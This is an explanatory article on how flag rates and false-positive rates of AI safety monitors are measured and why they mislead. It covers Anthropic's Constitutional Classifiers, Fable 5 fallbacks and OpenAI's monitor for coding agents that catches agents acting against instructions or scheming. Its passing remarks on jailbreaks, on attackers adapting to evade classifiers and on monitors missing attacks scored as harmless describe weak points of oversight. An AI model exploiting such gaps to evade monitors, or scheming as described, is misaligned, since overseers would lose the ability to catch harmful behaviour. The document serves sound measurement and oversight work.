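# Flag rates and false-positive rates of deployed monitors: how they are estimated and why they drift

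## What a flag rate and a false-positive rate measure

A monitor is a classifier that watches a running system and flags the cases that look harmful. Network administrators run monitors over their logs to catch intruders, police forces run them over camera footage to find wanted people, and AI companies run them over conversations with their models. A case may be a log entry, a face, or an exchange (one user message with the model's reply). The monitor may be a small program, a language model acting as a judge, or a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it watches.

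Operators of a monitor want to know how often it flags something harmless, because a false flag can block a legitimate question or send a police officer after the wrong person. They can count flags, because the monitor records each one. To count false flags, they would also need to know which cases were harmless, and live cases almost never come with that information. Operators can therefore measure the flag rate directly but have to estimate the false-positive rate. The two rates are different quantities, though they are nearly equal under some conditions.

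### Thresholds and rates

Most monitors score each case and flag those that score at or above a threshold the operator picks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting weapons information from its Claude models. A probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores.

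A flag is correct if it matches the ground-truth label, which is the best available judgement of whether the case is harmful. Trained reviewers usually make that judgement by applying a written policy, so "harmless" means only that the policy permits the case. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that in content moderation, experts who check a language model's false positives typically find material close to the policy line and rarely anything plainly benign.

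An invented example will help to keep the quantities apart. Suppose that a company's model handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. The monitor catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. In round numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 5,800 | 9,994,200 | 10,000,000 |

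Five rates come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what one divides by.

- Prevalence (π) is the share of all cases that are harmful: 1,000 out of 10 million, or 0.01%.
- The flag rate (q) is the share of all cases that the monitor flags: 5,800 out of 10 million, or 0.058%.
- The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.
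- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 5,000 out of 9,999,000, or 0.05%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: 800 out of 5,800, or about 14%.

The FPR and TPR at the chosen threshold make up the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one.

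Researchers like the AUROC because it needs no threshold, but that is also a weakness when a monitor looks for rare harms. If a monitor scores 1% of harmless cases above every harmful case and the other 99% below every harmful case, its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches no harmful cases at any threshold with an FPR under 1%. The monitor in the running example could have an AUROC of only about 0.90, if it ranked the cases below its threshold no better than chance, and it would still be far more useful to a company that can tolerate an FPR of 0.05%.

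### From the flag rate to the false-positive rate

Every flag falls on either a harmful case or a harmless one. Harmful cases make up a share π of the traffic and the monitor flags a share TPR of them. Harmless cases make up the remaining 1 − π, and the monitor flags a share FPR of those. Adding the two gives

q = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

In the example this is 0.008% + 0.05% = 0.058%. The first term cannot be negative, so dropping it gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate that requires no labels beyond a rough idea of prevalence:

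FPR ≤ q / (1 − π).

With π at 0.01%, the division changes almost nothing, and the bound is 0.058%. The true figure is 0.05%.

Subtracting FPR from both sides of the identity gives q − FPR = π·(TPR − FPR), so the flag rate and the FPR never differ by more than the prevalence. If the company knew that 0.01% of its exchanges were harmful, it could conclude from the flag count alone that its FPR lies between 0.048% and 0.058%.

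That gap is small in absolute terms, but it can be large relative to the FPR even when harm is rare. Suppose the company improved its monitor until it wrongly flagged only 0.001% of harmless exchanges, about 100 of them, and still caught 800 harmful ones. The flag rate would be 0.009%, nine times the FPR. The flag rate is a good approximation of the FPR when harm is rare and most flags are wrong, but the second condition stops holding as monitors improve.

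Cunningham and colleagues refer to low false-positive rates, but the production figures they report are flag rates, which they define as "the proportion of queries refused". For any monitor that does better than chance, the flag rate is higher than the false-positive rate, so using one for the other overstates the false positives.

The flag rate can, however, greatly overstate how much harm there is. In the running example it overstates prevalence almost sixfold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* applies the same identity to language models that label posts. With a prevalence of 0.1% and an FPR of 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false, so measured prevalence is nearly double the true figure. Missed violations reduce the overstatement only slightly, and a labeller that misses a tenth of them still overstates prevalence by about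 90%.

### The base-rate effect

When one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless exchanges can have 86% of its flags turn out false. Harmless exchanges are so common that even this low error rate produces about five false flags for every harmful exchange. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and ignore how common the condition is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on this fallacy.

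The classic application to monitoring comes from computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Two records in 100,000 then belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false, so its precision is about 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to about 58%. But if the FPR rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to around 2%, even with perfect detection.

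Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits an intrusion detector's performance. The same is true in the running example. Raising the TPR from 80% to 100% lifts precision from 14% to 17%, while halving the FPR instead lifts it to 24%.

Axelsson's traffic figures were assumptions, which he called subjective. With no experiments on intrusion detection to use, he estimated how many false alarms a person would tolerate from studies of operators in power stations and mills. Those studies suggested that most people would lose trust in an alarm well before half of its alerts were false. The arithmetic does not depend on either assumption. When he compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting it.

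One can put the whole effect in a single line by working with odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR].

The first bracket is the ratio of harmful to harmless exchanges in the traffic, which is 1 to 9,999 in the running example. The second bracket depends on the monitor and its operating point. Here it is 80% divided by 0.05%, or 1,600, so the monitor is 1,600 times as likely to flag a harmful exchange as a harmless one. Multiplying the two brackets gives 0.16, or four true flags for every 25 false ones.

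This is why precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in use. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models as monitors, therefore recomputes precision for a base rate that might occur in deployment. *HALLMARK* (2026) does the same for tools that check whether a paper's references are real. If 2% of references are fabricated, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0% as a checker, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false. By the odds formula, this means the checker was only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a genuine one.

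*HALLMARK* points out that TPR and FPR do not depend on prevalence, so a ranking of tools by the ratio of TPR to FPR carries over from the benchmark to any deployment with the same kinds of cases. Precision does change with prevalence, so a tool's precision on the benchmark does not apply to a deployment where prevalence differs.

### Two rates with one name

On the same day, a monitor can flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges and be wrong in 86% of its flags. People call both figures its false-positive rate. Statisticians call the 86% figure the false discovery rate, but even people who know the distinction use the terms loosely. Axelsson defines the false alarm rate as the chance of an alarm when there is no intrusion, but in the same article writes of a 50% false alarm rate when he means that half of the alarms are false.

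On 27 February 2020 the Metropolitan Police used facial recognition cameras at Oxford Circus in London to scan 8,600 faces against a watchlist. The software produced eight alerts, of which seven were wrong, according to the official figures in The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London*. The error rate could be reported as 0.081% of faces scanned or 87.5% of alerts.

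Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group that opposes the technology, prefers the second way of counting, and by its tally 150 of the 175 matches in the force's deployments between 2016 and May 2023 were false. The police quoted one false match per 6,000 faces, or 0.017%. Strictly, an FPR would divide by only the faces that were not on the watchlist, but the difference is negligible because so few people in a crowd are wanted. The group accuses the force of making the system look far more accurate than it is. It gives the example of an imaginary deployment that scans 100,000 people, makes 17 false matches and finds nobody on the watchlist, for which the police could still report an error rate of 0.017%.

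The complaint is partly justified. People can't tell from the 0.017% figure that six alerts in seven were wrong, and an officer about to stop someone needs to know that. But the imaginary deployment also shows a weakness in Big Brother Watch's measure. If nobody on the watchlist walks past, every alert is false however good the software is, and the measure would put the error rate at 100%. The police figure is more useful to a passer-by who wants to know the chance of a wrongful alert.

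Neither number can be calculated from the other without more information. The BBC News article *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported in October 2025 that the force now put its false alert rate at 0.0003%, over more than three million scanned faces. That is about ten false alerts. Calculating the share of alerts that were false also requires the number of correct alerts.

### What counts as one case

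All of these rates depend on what the operator counts as a case. Suppose a monitor falsely flags each harmless exchange independently with probability 0.05%. The chance that it flags a session of 50 harmless exchanges at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^50, or about 2.5%. At the same rate, a user with 1,000 harmless exchanges in a year has a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

Independence is a strong assumption because the exchanges in a session tend to resemble each other. A nurse who asks about drug doses all afternoon may draw several false flags while most users draw none. With this clustering, the same number of false flags affects a smaller share of sessions. If the monitor flagged either all of a session or none of it, the session rate would fall back to 0.05%.

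Precision also changes when flags are counted by session instead of by exchange. If the 10 million exchanges are divided into 200,000 sessions of 50, and the 1,000 harmful exchanges are in 100 of those sessions, ten in each, then a monitor with independent errors flags practically all of the 100 harmful sessions and about 4,900 harmless ones. The TPR by session is nearly 100%, the FPR is 2.5% and precision is 2%, compared with 80%, 0.05% and 14% for the same flags counted by exchange.

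Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and admitted avoiding it by treating every ten log records as one event. Prevalence can also be measured in a different unit from the one a monitor checks. *HALLMARK* cites 53 papers with fabricated references among 4,841 at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, or about 1.1%. But the tools check individual references, and a paper contains dozens of them, so the share of references that are fabricated must be well below the share of papers that contain one.

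A monitor that scores text as the model writes it makes many decisions within a single exchange. One flag blocks everything that follows, so a long reply has many chances to be blocked by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or fragments of words) so that one spuriously high score would not cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

### Three kinds of shift

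A monitor's rates hold for a particular stream of cases, and that stream may come to differ from the one the operator used to tune the monitor, a change called distribution shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three basic kinds of shift.

- In covariate shift the mix of inputs changes while each input remains as likely to be harmful as before, as when a chemistry department signs up for the service.
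- In prior probability shift the prevalence changes, while harmful cases as a group and harmless cases as a group look the same as they did.
- In concept shift the relation between inputs and labels changes, most simply because the meaning of "harmful" does, as when a company rewrites its policy.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that some authors used "concept drift" for any shift, while others gave conflicting definitions of covariate shift. Their own formal definitions are narrower than those above, because they restrict covariate shift to problems in which the inputs cause the label and prior probability shift to problems in which the label causes the inputs.

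Prior probability shift is the only one of the three kinds in which the flag rate and precision change while the TPR and FPR stay the same. If harmful exchanges in the running example became ten times as common and nothing else changed, the flag rate would rise from 0.058% to 0.13% and precision from 14% to 62%, even though the monitor would be no better. The other two kinds can change the FPR. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that shift often occurs in adversarial settings, where people change their behaviour to get past the classifier. They also describe cases in which the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and labels change together, which in 2012 they considered impossible to solve.

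## Counting flags in live traffic

An operator can count flags without labelling any cases, but it first has to decide which cases the monitor will score, whether the monitor will act on its flags, and how to handle its own tests. These decisions can easily double or halve the flag rate, and operators rarely publish all of them.

### From traffic to a count

The simplest method is to score all traffic. Anthropic's help pages describe automated checks on every user request to Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. An operator that only wants to know the flag rate can score a random sample instead, provided the sample covers the traffic the rate is supposed to describe. A sample of chats on a company's website is a poor guide to the flag rate on requests that programmers send to the same model from their own software.

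Operators choose how much of each interaction a monitor reads. The checks on Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's words, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), so a harmless question about a suspicious document can produce a flag.

A new monitor can start in shadow deployment, where it scores live traffic and records its flags, but nobody acts on them. Users get the same replies as before, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't affect them. Replies also aren't cut off, so a reviewer can read the whole exchange later.

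Shadow counts and live counts differ even for the same monitor, because people react when a monitor blocks them. Suppose the company in the running example switches from shadow deployment to live blocking. After half of the 5,800 blocked exchanges, the user rephrases the question and retries once, and the monitor blocks 80% of these retries. That adds 2,320 flags but only 2,900 exchanges, so the flag rate rises from 0.058% to 0.081%. If blocked users left instead, the rest of their exchanges would not take place, and the rate could rise or fall. Shadow counts also miss text when an older monitor is still blocking live traffic, because the older monitor cuts replies short and the new one cannot score what would have followed.

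Scoring every exchange with a good classifier takes a lot of compute, so some operators use a cascade. Anthropic, for example, screens exchanges with a probe and escalates only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the two stages use c₁ and c₂ units of compute per exchange and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average compute per exchange is c₁ + e·c₂. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. When they replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalated 5.5% of traffic, total compute fell roughly eightfold.

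Error rates in a cascade multiply:

FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂ and TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂,

where the second-stage rates apply only to escalated cases. Suppose the monitor in the running example is a cascade whose first stage escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges and 95% of harmful ones. The second stage then receives about 551,000 exchanges, of which 950 are harmful. To end up with 800 true flags and 5,000 false ones, it must flag 84% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.9% of the harmless ones. The second stage can never recover a harmful exchange that the first stage failed to escalate, which is why designers set the first threshold low. They also can't take FPR₂ from a test on ordinary traffic, because harmless exchanges that reach the second stage already look suspicious.

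In a two-stage monitor, either stage's output might appear in a log as a "flag". The first stage of Anthropic's probe cascade forwarded 5.5% of traffic, 110 times the 0.05% that the final decision flagged. OpenAI also uses a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its first stage, which only determines whether content relates to biology, so that stage's flag rate measures how often people talk about biology.

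The model may also refuse a request on its own. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both reach the developer as a "refusal", and another field identifies the classifier responsible. Counting refusals without checking that field mixes the monitor's flags with the model's own refusals.

Test traffic can also raise the flag rate. Companies attack their own systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and monitors flag these attacks far more often than ordinary use. If 10,000 test exchanges got into the log of the running example and the monitor flagged half of them, tests would make up one exchange in a thousand but 46% of the flags, and the flag rate would rise from 0.058% to 0.108%.

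The safest way to remove tests from the count is to mark them at the source. In their later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers access through a separate model name, which makes their queries easy to identify. Separately, to count how many queries in the campaign were real attacks, they included only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. An operator should not remove such users from live traffic, because that would lower the flag rate by construction and exclude harmless users with many false flags along with the attackers.

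### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published at least seven rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These rates differ in what they count.

| System | Subject | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | CBRN weapons | about 44% of traffic refused |
| 2025 improved version | CBRN weapons | about 1.74% "false-positive rate" |
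| 2025 improved version | Chemical weapons only | refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| 2026 rebuild of the 2025 design | CBRN weapons | 0.073% of traffic refused |
| 2026 exchange classifier | CBRN weapons | 0.038% of traffic refused |
| 2026 two-stage cascade | CBRN weapons | 0.036% of traffic refused |
| 2026 cascade with a probe | CBRN weapons | 0.050% of traffic refused |

The first three come from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They described the prototype's 44% flag rate as a substantial false-positive rate, which is reasonable in this case. Only a tiny share of the people on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, can be looking for weapons, so nearly all of those flags must have been false.

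The usually quoted figure of 0.38% is the increase in the refusal rate when classifiers were added. Sharma and colleagues measured it by comparing how often the system refused with and without the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai. The increase omits conversations that the classifiers flagged but the model would have refused anyway. Apart from chance variation between runs, the classifiers' flag rate was therefore 0.38 percentage points higher than the share of those conversations. A flag rate is an upper bound on the FPR, but an increase in refusals is not, because it omits some of the flags.

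The sample was also small for such a rare event. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations, and Anthropic reported in its announcement of the 2025 system that the increase was not statistically significant. If the 19 were simply a count of flags, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.23% to 0.59%, which excludes zero. But the increase is a difference between two refusal rates, which can be noisier because the model's own refusals add chance variation to both.

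The 2026 system was the cascade with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and reported a flag rate of 0.05%. A monitor in shadow deployment refuses nothing, so the "queries refused" in their definition must be those it would have refused. The period is also in some doubt, because in a chart comparing their four systems they describe the refusal rates as coming from the first week after deployment.

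The 0.05% flag rate includes every flag, right or wrong, so it is only an upper bound on the FPR. If 0.04% of queries were real attempts to get weapons information and the system caught all of them, the FPR would be 0.01%. If there were hardly any such attempts, the FPR would be close to 0.05%. Someone would have to read the flagged queries to find out which case is closer to the truth.

Other publications nevertheless present the number as a false-positive rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", and a United Nations University article gives a "0.05% false positive rate on production traffic (down from 0.38%)". The original paper's definition isn't restricted to harmless queries, and it should take precedence because the measurement comes from that paper. The mistake makes Anthropic's system look slightly worse than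 it is.

The comparison with 0.38% favors the new system more. The 87% drop that Anthropic advertises compares the new system's flag rate with the older system's increase in refusals. The older figure also covers only chemical weapons, which puts the new system at a disadvantage, since the 2025 version for all CBRN weapons had a rate of 1.74%. The older sample consists of conversations, while the new rate counts queries. If a conversation contained eight queries and each drew a flag independently with probability 0.05%, then 0.4% of conversations would contain a flag. The change of unit could therefore in principle account for the whole drop, although clustering of flags would reduce the effect.

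A better baseline is Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of the 2025 design for CBRN weapons, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's 0.050% is about a third lower. Two of their intermediate designs refused even less, so the reasons to prefer the final system are its low compute use and its resistance to attack. This comparison is also rough, because the systems did not all guard the same Claude model and their users may have asked for different things.

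Both teams set their thresholds on public data before measuring anything live. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers, one on the user's input and one on the model's output. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) while staying under several limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations.

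Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule for their rebuild of the 2025 design and for the exchange classifier, setting each threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, and one was almost twice the other, even though both thresholds were set on the same public data.

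Chance can explain some of a gap like this when the calibration set is small. In a set of 10,000 conversations, only ten would score above the threshold, and the true rate there could be anywhere from half the target to almost double. With 100,000 conversations, the error shrinks to about 20% either way. The other likely cause is distribution shift, since people do not use Claude the way WildChat's contributors used ChatGPT. The 0.1% target is a flag rate, because some WildChat conversations may deserve a flag, although Cunningham and colleagues call it a false-positive rate in one place.

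### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader monitors. The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and said in its launch post that fallbacks occur in less than 5% of sessions on average.

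The 0.05% of queries from the earlier shadow deployment is for a Sonnet 4.5 system that checked only for help with CBRN weapons, so it does not describe Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers also cover hacking, and at launch they sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model. The earlier figure is also a share of queries rather than sessions. If every session had 20 requests and 5% of sessions had a fallback, the share of requests that fell back could be anywhere from 0.25%, with one fallback in each affected session, to 5%, with all 20 requests falling back.

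An average over sessions also hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) charts Fable 5's fallback rate on several independent tests, including ProgramBench, where it was 100%. Someone whose work resembles that test would learn nothing useful from the 5%. Sharma and colleagues found a smaller difference with the 2025 classifiers, whose false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

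The flag rate began to change almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a fallback. By the time the article was published, the same question got a normal answer.

Whether that fallback was a false positive depends on the rule one applies. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so the classifier did what Anthropic wanted. The same post, however, counts blocked requests of this kind as false positives and describes a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but blocked out of caution. The classifier may have made few mistakes on biology questions under the launch policy, but it got nearly every harmless one wrong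 if the test is whether the question was dangerous.

That post, dated 7 August 2026, announced a retrained classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, made new training data from them, and checked that the result still generally caught harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends). In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The post gives no absolute rate, and the effect on Fable 5's overall fallback rate depends on how many of its fallbacks concerned biology. If 5% of sessions had fallen back, half of them only because of biology, the rate would drop to about 2.9%. If biology had been the only cause in a fifth of them, the rate would drop to a little over 4%.

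An 85% fall in fallbacks does not determine how far false positives fell. Suppose that 10 of every 100 old fallbacks were for dangerous requests and that the new classifier still flags all ten. Five of the 15 remaining flags are then false, down from 90, so false positives have fallen by 94%. If the 15 flags instead included only five of the ten dangerous requests, ten flags would be false and five dangerous requests would have got through.

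Anthropic published rates by traffic and by organisation for another of Fable 5's safeguards, which limits help with building frontier language models. The safeguard originally weakened the model's answers without telling the user, but complaints led Anthropic to replace this with visible fallbacks. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The original system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, added that the affected traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

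The second number changes how to interpret the first. Suppose those organisations accounted for all the requests the safeguard affected. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, it would affect 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 3% of all traffic, it would affect 1%. Either way, most customers would never be affected, and a few would be affected regularly. Anthropic published both numbers when the model came out, so they were forecasts.

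### OpenAI's monitor of coding agents

OpenAI runs a monitor on its internal AI coding agents to catch them acting against their instructions or their users' intentions. Here a case is a trajectory, the record of an agent's steps on a task. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

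"Tens of millions" of trajectories could mean 20 million, which gives a rate of one alert in 20,000 (0.005%), or 90 million, which gives one in 90,000 (0.0011%). Many of the alerts also came from deliberate red-teaming. If half of them did, the rate on ordinary work would be about half as high, and if nine-tenths did, it would be about a tenth as high. Together, the two uncertainties span a factor of more than 20, so we can conclude little from the figure except that such alerts are rare.

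When alerts are rare, people can read them all. A thousand in five months is about seven a day, and OpenAI passed them to its safety and security teams for review. An operator that can review every alert could publish their precision along with their number. IT Brief UK also reports OpenAI's claim that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This suggests that the monitor misses few of the cases employees would notice, but it doesn't show how many of the alerts were false.

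### What a published flag rate should state

For the running example, an informative statement might read as follows:

From 1 to 30 June, version 4 of our weapons monitor ran in shadow deployment on all chat and API traffic. Its final stage flagged 5,800 of 10,000,000 exchanges, in 5,000 of 200,000 sessions. We excluded registered test accounts and did not count the model's own refusals.

The dates and the version number matter because operators retune their monitors, sometimes within days of launch. The topic a monitor covers also matters, because a monitor for all of biology will flag more than one for weapons only. Raw counts are better than a percentage alone, since they let a reader work out the sampling error and see whether the company divided by exchanges or by sessions. A company with very uneven traffic should also give the rate for the groups it flags most, such as chemists or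 security researchers.

The company can report the resulting 0.058% of exchanges as an approximate upper bound on its FPR, but not as the FPR itself. For a more exact estimate, it needs people to read some of the 5,800 exchanges.

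## Estimating false positives from reviewed cases

We assume for now that trained reviewers always judge a case correctly. They can't read 10 million exchanges, so the company has to choose which ones they see, and that choice determines which rates it can estimate. Reviewing a few hundred flagged exchanges is enough for a good estimate of the FPR. The TPR is much harder to estimate because it depends on the harmful exchanges that the monitor missed, which are scattered among millions of harmless ones.

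### A sample of flags

A share 1 − precision of all flags are false, so false flags make up q(1 − precision) of all traffic. Dividing by the share of traffic that is harmless gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = q(1 − precision) / (1 − π).

The company knows the flag rate q from its count and can estimate precision by having reviewers read a random sample of flags. Only π, the share of exchanges that are harmful, depends on unflagged traffic. If 1% of exchanges were harmful, leaving π out would make the estimated FPR only 1% too low. This shortcut fails where harm is common. If a fifth of cases were harmful, as might happen among accounts already under suspicion, the estimate would be 20% too low.

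If reviewers read 500 of the 5,800 flagged exchanges and find that 69 are harmful, precision is 13.8% and the FPR is 0.058% × 0.862, or 0.05%. They would have to read about 860,000 randomly sampled exchanges from all traffic to find 500 flagged ones.

An exact 95% binomial confidence interval contains every true rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the one observed, and at least a 2.5% chance of one as low. For 69 true positives in 500 reviewed flags, the interval for precision runs from 10.9% to 17.1%, which puts the FPR between 0.048% and 0.052%. In relative terms, the precision estimate could be off by more than a fifth, but the FPR estimate by only about 4%, because the FPR depends on the share of flags that are false, which only varies between 83% and 89% over that interval.

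The false-positive rate (FPR) is harder to estimate from a sample of flags when the monitor is better, because fewer of the sampled flags are false. If the company's monitor produced only 900 flags, 100 of them false, a sample of 500 would contain about 56 false ones, and the binomial interval for the FPR would extend about a quarter of the estimate in each direction. But 900 flags are few enough for the reviewers to read them all.

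### Showing that the FPR is below a target

Before launch there are no live flags to sample. A company that wants to show an FPR below 0.1% has to run the monitor on exchanges it already knows to be harmless and count the false flags. The best possible result is none. If the true FPR is p, the chance of no false flags in N independent tests is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

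p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. Iyer (2015), a statistician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used it to calculate that a test needs at least 3,000 comparisons, all without error, to show a false match rate below 0.1%.

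Planning on the minimum of 3,000 harmless exchanges is risky, because a monitor with a true FPR of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of producing no false flags in that sample. With 19,500 exchanges, the company could allow up to 12 false flags and still conclude that the FPR is below 0.1%, and the same monitor would pass about 80% of the time.

Iyer also discusses the rule of 30, under which a tester who observes at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. For an expected rate of 0.1%, this takes 30,000 tests. The tester should fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who continues until the thirtieth error can't know how large the test will be.

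The company could use the same reasoning to set a threshold, by scoring 19,500 harmless exchanges and putting the threshold just low enough to flag the 12 with the highest scores. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, use a similar method for classifiers that return several plausible labels. They prove that the number of labelled examples needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error in the threshold, so halving that error takes about four times as many examples.

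Once the monitor is live, the company may not need to review cases, because the flag rate of 0.058% already puts the FPR below the 0.1% target. Review becomes necessary when the flag rate is above the target. At a flag rate of 0.12%, the reviewers would have to show that more than a sixth of the flags were correct.

### Harm among the unflagged

To estimate the TPR, the company also needs to know how much harm the monitor missed. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of all unflagged exchanges, or about 3,000, could still be harmful. Since the monitor caught about 800 harmful exchanges, the TPR could be as low as 21%, even though the point estimate is 100%. The 21% is a one-sided 95% limit. A two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% on each side, replaces the 3 in the rule with 3.7 and lowers the limit to 18%.

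The monitor in the example missed 200 harmful exchanges, or one in 50,000, so a sample of 10,000 had an 82% chance of containing none of them. A monitor that missed half of all harmful exchanges would still have a 45% chance of producing a sample with no misses.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studies this problem in legal document searches, where the parties want to know what share of the relevant documents a search retrieved. He points out that people who evaluate their own search by a single estimate have a perverse incentive to read few of the documents it did not retrieve. In the running example, a sample of only 1,000 unflagged exchanges would have a 98% chance of containing no harmful ones. The company could again report a TPR of 100%, although the lower limit would have fallen to 2.6%.

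Small samples can also inflate the estimate when they do find something. In a scenario Webber calculated, true recall is 25%, but estimates based on 100 documents from each side average 31%.

Webber compared several ways of calculating an interval for recall and found that the usual interval, based on a normal distribution, is often too narrow. He recommends a Bayesian method. It starts with prior distributions for the number of relevant documents among those the search retrieved and among those it did not, updates both with the samples, and simulates recall many times.

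With his preferred prior, the running example has a lower limit of about 24% and a median of about 78%. With a uniform prior, the same reviews give a lower limit of 18% and a median of 54%. The median depends largely on the prior because the reviewers found no missed harm from which to estimate it.

Reviewing more exchanges would resolve this, but it would take prohibitively long. By the rule of 30, the company would need to find about 30 missed exchanges to estimate their total number to within 30%. That would take 1.5 million reviews, or 50,000 hours at two minutes each.

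### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find missed harm sooner if they concentrate on unflagged exchanges with high scores. In stratified sampling, the company divides the exchanges into bands (strata) by score and draws a random sample from each. It then estimates the number of harmful exchanges as

Σ N_s · r_s / n_s,

where N_s is the number of exchanges in band s, n_s is the number that reviewers read and r_s is the number they found harmful. Each reviewed exchange stands for N_s / n_s exchanges in its band. The 10,000 reviews of unflagged exchanges might turn out like this:

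| Score | Exchanges | Reviewed | Harmful | Each stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 4,000 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Middle | 200,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Low | 9,774,200 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,887 | 0 |

The company now estimates that the monitor missed 200 harmful exchanges, which gives a TPR of 80%. But the low band could still contain up to about 14,700 harmful exchanges, even though 2,000 reviews there found none. If the company assumes nothing about that band, its lower limit for the TPR has fallen from 21% to about 5%. Sampling by score helps to the extent that the score tracks harm. It does little to find attacks that the monitor scores as harmless, which operators would most like to discover.

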